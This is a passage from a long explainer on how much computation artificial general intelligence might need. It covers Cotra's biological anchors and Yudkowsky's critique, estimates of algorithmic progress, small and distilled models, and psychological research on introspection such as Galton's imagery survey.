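In his reply to Cotra, Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computation evolution used is as poor a guide to what engineers will need to build AGI as the brain's energy use is. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw that much power.

He also thinks anyone could have predicted that the evolutionary figure was too high. People with an unlimited computer and no idea how to design a mind would rerun evolution, and every useful idea after that reduces the computation needed. For people who insist on using biology, he suggests a scale that runs from all of evolution's computation down to that of a single brain. He roughly estimates that by 2021, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors, had already lowered the requirement by about ten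 orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how quickly the next ideas will come, so he thinks the scale can't be used to predict a date.

This is a good argument against treating evolution's total as a best guess, but a weaker one against treating it as an upper bound. A brain shows that 20 watts can be enough for a mind, but not when computers will achieve the same. In an essay written as a dialogue, Yudkowsky has Cotra's side object that he can't call the estimate both too high and too uninformative to be a bound. He grants that the objection has some merit, then separates the two claims. He thinks the method is very uninformative, and his own view of AI leads him to think its dates are too late.

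He doubted that Cotra's brain-sized networks gave a bound, because he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In the comments, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy defended a limited version of the bound. If researchers soon find the best algorithm for whatever computing power they have, AI will match biology when it has the same computation to work with, or sooner if evolution's algorithm was not the best. But this reasoning supports only the lifetime and evolution anchors, which count the computation biology used. The other anchors extrapolate from the networks of 2020, which could stop improving before they reach human ability.

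Carl Shulman, who has written about AI and evolution, defended the focus on computation. He thinks computing power explains more of the progress because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of AI researchers has grown by only a few. Kosoy answered that even a constant number of researchers produces new algorithms every year. She doubted that older methods could match AlphaGo or GPT-3 with any reasonable amount of extra computation. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the brain-sized networks deserve less weight than Cotra gave them, but thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough even with 2020 methods.

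### What went wrong with the forecast?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the difficult things right but that her forecast for AGI was about twenty years too late. By 2022, she had moved her own median forecast to 2040. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, which also covers Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was around 200%.

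Altogether, they expected effective training computation, which accounts for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The middle of Cotra's range is about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP. Closing that gap would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

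Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a single paper on how far the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen. Alexander says later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where there is more left to discover.

The 2030 date is still a forecast, and the correction mostly concerns how quickly developers close the gap. It doesn't show which anchor is right. Alexander notes that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor for a brain-sized network with examples lasting hours to days, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The date is therefore less sensitive to the evolution anchor than critics feared, but for the same reason, an accurate date wouldn't show that the evolution anchor is right.

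He thinks we can already rule out the anchor with the shortest examples, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, not the length of the tasks the finished system can do. She allowed that skills learned over seconds might carry over to much longer tasks. OpenAI's system for the video game *Dota 2* learned with a horizon of about two minutes but played well in games that lasted about twenty minutes.

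In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a criticism that was new to him, from a reader named David Schneider-Joseph. To estimate how much less efficient AI was than a brain, Cotra relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, along with the energy efficiency of a graphics chip. Most of these would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain very little information about the algorithms of 2020. This is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's complaint. The amount of computation needed depends on what people know about building minds, which comparisons with kidneys or leaves don't measure.

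Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and Alexander thinks that hasn't happened. The closest candidate was the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they compute for longer before answering. Alexander considers this too small to count, but people could reasonably disagree, because the discovery changed how developers use their computing power.

### Did evolution just get lucky?

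Evolution's total is an upper bound only if a second attempt would also succeed. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) explain why we can't infer this from the first attempt's success. Any beings intelligent enough to ask how they evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, whether this happens on half of all Earth-like planets or on one in a billion. If it is one in a billion, rerunning evolution until it succeeded would take about a billion attempts on average, which at 10^41 FLOP each comes to 10^50 FLOP.

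Animals outside our own line of descent are better evidence of how easily evolution produces intelligence. Our ancestors had to become intelligent for us to be asking the question, but octopuses and crows did not. Octopuses can solve mazes and open jars. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like creature with a simple nervous system. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and the ancestors of birds separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. So evolution got from simple nervous systems to flexible problem-solving several times on one planet, which would be surprising if that required an extremely unlikely event.

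This evidence doesn't cover the earliest or latest steps in the evolution of intelligence. Octopuses, crows and humans may all have inherited neurons from one lucky ancestor, and neither octopuses nor crows do science. As far as we know, the ability to do science evolved only once.

The last step, from ape to human, may have taken relatively little computation. If 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time during the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, each with a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s, together they would have performed about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, less than a millionth of evolution's total. That could mean the step is easy to find, or that our ancestors were lucky. Because of the selection effect, we can't tell which just by looking at ourselves.

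Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection can be answered wholly or partly, depending on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is unresolved. Some philosophers think that existing is evidence for theories that imply more observers. If intelligence evolved easily, it would be common in the universe, so on this view our existence favours easy evolution and the objection disappears. On the main rival view, our existence alone doesn't favour easy evolution, and evidence from other animals and the timing of evolution on Earth only partly answers the objection. Cotra's 10% for "more than any of these" would have to cover the possibility that we were very lucky.

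### Why does a person need so little training?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares the computation needed to produce a worker with the computation that worker uses in a year. The ratio is about 20 for a human engineer, while Karnofsky's figure for an AI is several hundred million. The human ratio is just the engineer's age in years, because a brain does about as much computation per second when it learns as when it works. Training a neural network takes only a few times as much computation per word as running it, so Karnofsky's figure implies that the AI needs something like a hundred million years of experience.

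No AI system had used close to that much. GPT-3's training included 100 lifetimes of reading, or about 3,000 years, so its ratio was probably under 10,000. Larger ratios come from extrapolating to networks the size of a brain. Running Cotra's network for a year takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the ratio is about 30 million for her shortest examples and 100 billion for her medium ones. Karnofsky's figure falls between these two. Much of Byrnes's puzzle is therefore about a forecast, though even GPT-3 needed far more experience than a person.

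Byrnes's own explanation is that the brain may have a better learning algorithm. If researchers find it, an AGI might also need only about 20 years of experience.

Another possibility is that evolution did most of the training. If we add its 10^41 FLOP to the computation used in raising the engineer, the ratio rises from 20 to about 3 × 10^18, far above any of the figures for AI. Childhood would then be more like the brief adjustment that developers make to a trained model before giving it a particular job. But that adjustment starts with all of the model's parameters, whereas babies inherit only what fits in the genome, which is much smaller, so their head start can't be a large store of facts.

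For a given amount of training computation, language models do best with a certain balance between network size and amount of data. By the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, a network as large as a brain should learn for millions of years. Shulman has suggested that people die too soon to reach this balance. Evolution may have made up for our ancestors' short lives with large brains, since larger networks tend to learn more from each example.

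Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He doesn't think the brain's memory is large enough for the argument to work, and people's skills often level off when they still have many years left to practise. He also sees no reason to expect the cortex to follow a rule derived from transformers.

Even if Shulman is right, a machine wouldn't need millions of years of experience to match a person, since people need only about 20. His explanation implies that a smaller network could reach the same level with less total computation by learning for longer. Its ratio of training computation to running computation would be higher, but only because running it would take so little computation. So a high ratio doesn't by itself mean that training takes a lot of computation.

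If Byrnes is right about both the ratio and the brain's 10^14 FLOP/s, training an artificial engineer from scratch would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than AlphaStar's training took. One RTX 4090 would need about 24 years, and about 290 of them could finish in a month if the learning can be split between machines. A child's education can't be split this way, because a child has to learn to count before learning algebra, and nobody knows how much this would limit an algorithm like the brain's.

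## What has the record of AI shown about the cost of intelligence?

Developers have trained each generation of AI systems with more computation than the last, and most new abilities have appeared in the largest systems. But once one system has an ability, the computation needed to train another system with the same ability falls several-fold each year.

The computation needed for a given ability can fall even as the largest training runs grow. Suppose the largest runs grow fourfold each year, while better methods cut the computation needed for any given ability sixfold each year. After two years, abilities that were new at the start take a thirty-sixth as much computation to produce, but the largest run is sixteen times as large. Developers have used better methods to get more ability rather than to use less computation.

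### Scaling laws and the Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that throughout the history of AI, general methods that use more computation, mainly search and learning, had beaten methods that relied on researchers' understanding of a problem. In the 1970s, for example, some speech recognition programs contained a lot of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that had much less built-in knowledge and used much more computation. The same happened in chess, Go and computer vision. Built-in knowledge usually helped at first but later hindered progress.

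Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about which research strategy works best as computation gets cheaper, not about the least computation that intelligence requires. It fits quite well with the idea that intelligence has a short core algorithm, since the methods that succeeded were simple and general.

A year later, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed how regular the benefits of computation are in language models. These models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their average error falls along a smooth curve as developers use more training computation, *C*:

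- error = floor + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

The floor is the part of the text that no model could predict, and *b* is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a *b* of 0.093 from its own experiments and cites 0.154 from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which used different data. At 0.154, ten times the computation removes about 30% of the avoidable error. Removing half of the avoidable error takes about 90 times the computation at 0.154 and about 1,700 times at 0.093.

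Developers paid for these improvements because they brought useful abilities. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. By outside estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4 in 2025, some 1,600 times as much. That is 500 times what a human brain performs in its first 32 years by Cotra's estimate, or 5,000 times by Byrnes's. Companies publish few such figures now, so the growth since then is easier to see in their spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023.

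### Does this record count against Yudkowsky?

Yudkowsky expected insight to matter far more than computation. One critic argues that the following decade would have extremely surprised anyone who believed him, because nearly every success of deep learning, from speech recognition to AlphaGo, used more computation than earlier systems had.

In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. He also couldn't think of any notable predictions of his own about what AI would do before AGI. But he doubted that a larger GPT would match a person. He thought machines had learned "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking" and could do a great deal of it.

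His defenders can say that the record shows only how much computation inefficient methods need. This is a good defence of his claim about the 286, since no number of large training runs could show that a superintelligence wouldn't find a method that needs less computation. But the record is evidence against the expectation that researchers would reach broad abilities through insight before they reached them by using more computation.

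Another defender says that deep learning isn't a step towards AGI, so the amount of computation it uses is irrelevant. The critic agrees that it would be irrelevant in that case, but thinks at least some of deep learning is a step towards human-like intelligence. Ngo tried to find a test that could settle this by asking about a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky replied that a system could do that without being able to do science, if it had read the arguments somewhere. Ngo pointed out that this made it hard to find tests on which they would predict different results. Since then, systems built on large language models have found some new results in mathematics, so it has become harder to maintain that their methods don't bring AI closer to doing science.

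Discovering efficient algorithms may itself require plentiful computation. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* thinks most of the ideas that made AI more efficient would never have appeared if computation had stayed expensive. The commenter argues that researchers found these ideas by trial and error, then told a neater story in their papers, and might not have run the experiments if each had cost twice as much. The commenter also says that when computation is scarce, researchers tend to spend their time on hand-made adjustments of little lasting value.

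### How fast does the cost of an ability fall?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation is needed each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on about 230 models and found that the computation needed fell threefold each year, for a total of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Estimates based on abilities are harder to make because models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, or standard test. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve, rising as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty and reaching 50% when the two are equal. They then found the capabilities and difficulties that best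 fitted 1,324 actual scores.

To separate better methods from more computation, they assumed that

- capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models within each family share the same methods and data but differ in training computation, so any difference in capability should come from the computation. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by about 0.297 per year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

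This number depends heavily on *k*. Two of the LLaMA families imply a four- or fivefold fall each year, while the third implies a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, reports a much faster rate. For each level on an index of AI abilities, the author fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them. From 2023 to 2025, the computation needed fell 16-fold per year on the median line, and 60-fold per year on an average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels mattered most. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

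Part of the difference is that MIRI measured how much compute developers needed to match an ability that already existed, when they knew it was possible and often roughly how someone had achieved it. MIRI's lines also follow the most efficient models, while Ho and colleagues' main estimate follows the most capable ones. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead, their estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

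MIRI's estimate also includes the training that models get after they have learned to predict text. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the estimate was too high for this and other reasons. Newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on benchmarks, to have seen the questions before, and to have learned to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that such reasoning improves a model about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training. But it also takes more computation per answer, so some of the apparent saving in training is computation that developers have moved to running the model.

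Lines like MIRI's also rest on few data points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions one that implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year. The author's own rough guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

The choice of performance target matters in image recognition, as it does with chess programs. Epoch AI notes that better algorithms look much more important when the target is hard.

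### Savings that only appear at scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs, but say they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues tested it on small models, with up to about 29 million parameters. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

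The two networks have different exponents in their scaling laws. The transformer's error falls faster as computation increases, so its advantage keeps growing. Most of the other improvements the researchers tried, such as better ways of encoding word order, saved a fraction of the computation that didn't grow with scale, usually less than half. Together with the switch to transformers, they cut computation 7.9-fold at small scale. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold, but the improvements partly overlap.

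Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the amount of computation in a typical notable training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

- Switching from LSTMs to early transformers: 352-fold
- Balancing network size and data as the Chinchilla study recommended: 3.7-fold
- Everything else they included: 2.6-fold
- Total: about 3,360-fold

Two changes account for most of the saving, and both matter more as training runs grow. If developers had switched to transformers in 2017 and invented nothing else, their advantage over LSTMs would still have grown each year because they were buying more chips. The efficiency of recent transformers seems to grow by about 63% per year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer is a constant factor of two.

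These numbers come from extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents could change them a lot. LSTMs might also have done better if people had tuned them for as many years as transformers. But the small-scale experiments don't depend on the extrapolation, and they matter for anyone who hopes to produce intelligence on a home computer. At 10^16 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 can perform in two minutes, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20. They estimate that hardware improved 32-fold over a decade.

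Data may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using different combinations of one published training method and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the computation needed 12-fold, while updating the method reduced it 3.7-fold. The measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This is less than the 44-fold reduction expected if the two savings multiplied, so the gains overlap in terms of computation, although Patel and Han report that they are mostly independent.

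Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from nearly all of it. They also think better methods contributed most by making very large training runs possible, a benefit their measure doesn't capture. Without these methods, networks become unstable or run out of memory as they grow.

The computation behind Grok 4 was 5,000 times Byrnes's estimate for a person's first 32 years. The table shows how long it would take for that computation to fall to Byrnes's estimate if each rate continued.

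| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Years to fall 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Most efficient models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models of their time | 6-fold | 5 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, extended to large scale | 2.1-fold | 11 |
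| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 19 |

Nothing guarantees that any of these rates will continue, and the result would be another Grok 4, not a von Neumann.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the fast rates are misleading. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency at most about tenfold since 2018, or about 30% per year. He says he wrote this quickly and isn't an expert. Epoch AI also finds the fast rates puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, but their algorithms don't look that different.

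Byrnes thinks this history suggests that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a given method allows, though he considers it fairly weak evidence. If he is right, better algorithms alone are unlikely to reduce the computation needed to train language models by a factor of thousands. He expects AGI to need little computation because he expects it to use a different method.

### What can one gaming card run now?

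Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. The RTX 5090, the successor to the card in Byrnes's estimate, cost under $2,500.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023 with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. Ten months later Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33% with 14 billion, less than a hundredth as many. In July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74%, almost the same as OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

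A model with 32 billion parameters performs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. At five tokens per second, a little faster than most people speak, it needs 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 1/260 of what an RTX 4090 can do. At 4 bits per parameter, the model fits in the card's memory. Such models can use the spare computing capacity to write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

This seems to favour Byrnes. He allowed three years for people to improve the algorithm before an AGI could run on one gaming card, and the lag for language models has been a year or less. If somebody builds an AGI in a data centre and the pattern holds, a gaming card could soon run an AGI too.

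But the pattern may not hold. Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and it warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The systems that small models are catching up with also aren't AGIs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two that led its index of capabilities, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The lag shows how quickly existing abilities come to need less computation, but not how much computation the missing ones will need.

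### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Some much smaller networks have done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so knowing many facts doesn't help much.

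In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters. One part of the network updates quickly and works on details, while another updates slowly and is supposed to guide it. The network produces an answer, then repeats the whole process to improve it, up to 16 times. The developers reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, which was better than some large language models of the time.

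ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found that the system scored 32% on puzzles kept hidden from developers. The foundation then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size came within about five points, so the brain-inspired structure made little difference. Repeatedly improving the answer mattered much more, and a single extra round raised the score by 13 points.

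The network learned each puzzle's rule mostly from that puzzle's own examples and carried little over from one puzzle to another. When it answers, it gets only the new grid and a label for the puzzle, so it has to learn the rule beforehand by training on the puzzle's example pairs, along with many rotated, reflected and recoloured copies. When ARC Prize trained it only on examples from the puzzles it would face, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% when the other training puzzles were included.

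In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle, the answer and the old notes, then uses the notes to revise the answer, and repeats this process many times. She reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize measured about 40% and 6%.

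The model has a very short description but needs more computation than that suggests, because it uses the same parameters repeatedly. A grid can have 900 squares, and the network may process it about 240 times. At two FLOP per parameter per square, that comes to about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. The system also solves about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes a vote among the answers, which brings the total to around 3 × 10^15 FLOP. A language model with 32 billion parameters could generate over 45,000 tokens with that much computation. Still, an RTX 4090 running at full speed could do it in less than a minute.

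An even smaller system, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and gets no training before it sees a puzzle. It trains on each puzzle separately for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card and solves about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

The tiny networks are the best examples of systems that pick up new rules with little computation, and they didn't learn from a larger model. But they can't hold a conversation, or even attempt a new puzzle without more training. People also supplied some of the knowledge, such as the fact that rotating or recolouring a puzzle usually leaves its rule intact. Large models quickly overtook them, passing 90% on ARC-AGI-1 before the end of 2025. So the tiny networks are evidence that some kinds of reasoning need far fewer parameters than a language model has, but weak evidence that general intelligence does too.

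### Who paid for the small models?

Small language models are much more general, but many of them learned from larger ones. In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to imitate the output of a large one, the teacher. If a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", ordinary text supplies only the word that came next, perhaps "mat". A teacher can supply the probabilities of "mat", "sofa", "floor" and every other word, so the student learns more from each example. Developers can also have the teacher write worked solutions and train the student on those.

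An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much computation as training BERT. But DistilBERT was trained with BERT as its teacher, so training both models took 103% as much computation as training BERT alone.

Epoch AI's figures for gaming cards show that Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of the same size that it had trained on text written by its much larger R1 model. The new version scored 62%. It used no more computation per token than the original, though it wrote much longer answers.

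Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may explain much of the fall in running costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold per year, or about threefold after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Byrnes thinks this threefold fall is mostly because the larger models keep improving, so the small models trained on them can reach scores that once required a large model.

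A distilled model shows that an ability can fit in a small network and run with little computation. It doesn't show that anyone could have trained that network without the large one. But developers can use the large network to train any number of small ones, and the more they train, the less of its training computation each one accounts for.

Small models can also inherit from large ones through their data. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built nanochat, a small system that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

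- 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but the last one depended partly on a large model. Nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To build the collection, researchers had a language model with 70 billion parameters grade a sample of pages, then trained a small program to grade the rest in the same way. The large model therefore helped select the $73 system's training data, but the $73 doesn't include the cost of training that model.

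Karpathy thinks much of a language model's size is used to store information from the internet, and that developers could leave most of that information out. In 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that would give up encyclopaedic knowledge to gain ability. It might not store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and be able to look up the date. He later guessed that in twenty years people might have a productive conversation with a core of only a billion parameters.

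At one byte per parameter, a billion-parameter model would take up one gigabyte, a tenth of Byrnes's lower estimate of what an adult knows. Running it at five tokens per second would take 10^10 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a gaming card can do. The 1995 home computer would need 20 seconds for each token, and a 286 could hold at most a sixtieth of the model in memory.

Nobody knows how far ability can be separated from knowledge. A doctor who had to look up every symptom would be slow, and might not know what to look up. Ruthenis's argument that general reasoning is useful only to a mind with a rich model of the world applies here too. Looking things up also moves some of the storage to other computers without removing the need for it.

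Karpathy doesn't expect anyone to build such a core directly. In 2024 he argued that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need the large ones to rewrite the internet into better training material. Byrnes expects future AGI to learn without relying on human-written data, so it wouldn't need large models to prepare its training material. If he is right, the computation used for today's large models may have little bearing on how much an AGI needs.

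## Does the experience of thinking mislead us about what intelligence needs?

We can't tell from the brain or the record of AI how much computation the best possible mind would need, so people rely partly on intuition. Everyone who estimates how much computation thinking takes has spent a lifetime thinking, and can easily treat that experience as evidence. One objection is that hard thinking feels like a lot of work, so people assume it takes a lot of computation. Another is that people who think for a living overrate what thinking can do, so they forget how much else a discovery takes.

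Both complaints depend on the assumption that people are poor judges of how minds work, including their own. Some of the evidence for this dates back to a Victorian questionnaire in which people described their mental image of their breakfast table.

### Galton's breakfast table

The English scientist Francis Galton studied how vividly people see things in their mind's eye. For *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), he asked people to picture that morning's breakfast table and report how bright and sharp the image was, and whether the china, toast and mustard had their natural colours.

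He began with friends in science, expecting them to give the most accurate answers. Most told him they had no mental images and that he was being fanciful. He compared them to a colour-blind man who hasn't yet discovered his defect. When he asked people outside science, many said they habitually saw clear, coloured pictures, and they were surprised that he seemed to doubt it. Each group had assumed that everyone else was like them.

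Galton then ranked written replies from 100 men, at least half of them distinguished in science or other intellectual work. The man at the top described his mental image as "Brilliant, distinct, never blotchy", while the man at the bottom wrote "My powers are zero", though he could remember the table. Galton noticed that people without mental images could still describe what they had seen in lifelike detail, and that some had become painters of the rank of Royal Academicians. So two people can have the same ability but experience using it very differently.

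The German psychologist Gustav Fechner had already found that imagery varies widely and that he himself had little or none, according to *Fechner, Taine and Galton*, an article on the psychologist David Marks's website.

Galton also claimed there was "no doubt whatever" that scientists as a class had feeble imagery. Psychology textbooks repeated this for over a century. Brewer and Schommer-Aikins tested it in *Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery* (2006) by giving Galton's questions to modern scientists and students. They wrote to 72 male professors of physics and chemistry and got 35 usable replies. All 35 reported some imagery, and only two reported a very weak image. The professors' images were slightly less vivid than the students', but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

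Half the professors didn't reply, and those without images may have been less likely to answer, as Galton suspected of his own sample. With only 35 replies, the study could easily have missed a rare condition. But both the study and Galton's own data are good evidence against the claim that most scientists lack imagery. At most seven of his 100 men had no image, and the man in the middle of the ranking said his was fairly clear. Brewer and Schommer-Aikins conclude that a few striking early replies shaped how Galton read the rest.

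The differences between people are real, though. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues coined the term "aphantasia" for a lifelong lack of mental images, which affects at most a few people in a hundred. A 2022 experiment found physical evidence for it. Most people's pupils shrink a little when they imagine something bright, but the experiment found no such response in people with aphantasia. Zeman's later surveys found that people with aphantasia were more likely to work in science and mathematics than people with extremely vivid imagery. Galton may therefore have been partly right, but the respondents were volunteers and may not be typical.

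Inner speech also varies from person to person. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that goes off at random and asks what was in their mind just before the beep. In a 2008 study of 30 students, he and Christopher Heavey found inner speech in about a quarter of the sampled moments. Some students had none, while others had it in as many as three quarters of their samples. About a fifth of all samples contained thoughts with neither words nor images. These differences may lead people to opposite views on whether thinking is a kind of language, with each view seeming obvious to those who hold it.

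### What kind of mistake is it?

The philosopher David Berman named the "typical mind fallacy" and used Galton's survey to illustrate it. Alexander (2009), in *Generalizing From One Example*, popularised the idea and extended it from mental imagery to personality. As a schoolteacher, he tried the creative lessons he would have loved as a child, but they failed, and he had more success with teaching similar to the kind he had hated.

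The physicist E. T. Jaynes described a different mistake, the mind projection fallacy: treating one's own state of knowledge as a property of the world. If a coin has landed under a cup, the 50% chance of heads describes our knowledge, since the coin already shows either heads or tails. Someone who concludes that intelligence must need something enormous because it seems mysterious is making this mistake. The mystery comes from what people don't know about intelligence, and it may disappear as they learn more.

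Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to things that aren't human. For example, someone might assume that an AI will get bored, or that it will find long division harder than recognising a face, as people do.

None of these quite fits a person who thinks reasoning must take a lot of computation because it feels hard. That person starts with a judgment about their own brain, not about other minds. To show that the judgment is wrong, we need evidence that people can't see how their own thinking works.

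### How well do people know their own thinking?

The classic evidence is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the one they thought was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

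Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants. They concluded that people explain their own judgements mostly by applying the same common-sense theories they would apply to a stranger, rather than by observing their own thinking.

Critics thought this went too far. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that some of the experiments asked people for something they couldn't have known. Researchers who give two groups different versions of a story can compare the groups to see what difference a passage made, but each participant has read only one version. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are fairly accurate when they say aloud what they are thinking while they solve a problem, but less accurate when asked later to explain why they thought as they did.

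In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out a separate problem with the stocking experiment. Shoppers usually looked along the row from left to right and may have kept preferring the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. In that case, position mattered only because it determined the order in which shoppers saw the pairs, and those who denied choosing by position were telling the truth.

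People can often report the steps of a problem they are working on, but they are much worse at identifying what caused a judgement. They can't directly report how much computation a thought took, because nobody feels neurons firing. Someone who says a thought took a lot of processing must be inferring it from something else, such as how long it took or how tired they were afterwards.

### Does reasoning need less computation than it seems to?

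The charge that effort misleads people goes like this:

1. Multiplying two large numbers feels like hard work, while recognising a face feels like nothing.
2. People take this feeling as a measure of how much processing is going on.
3. The feeling is a bad measure, because the brain does a great deal of processing to recognise a face.
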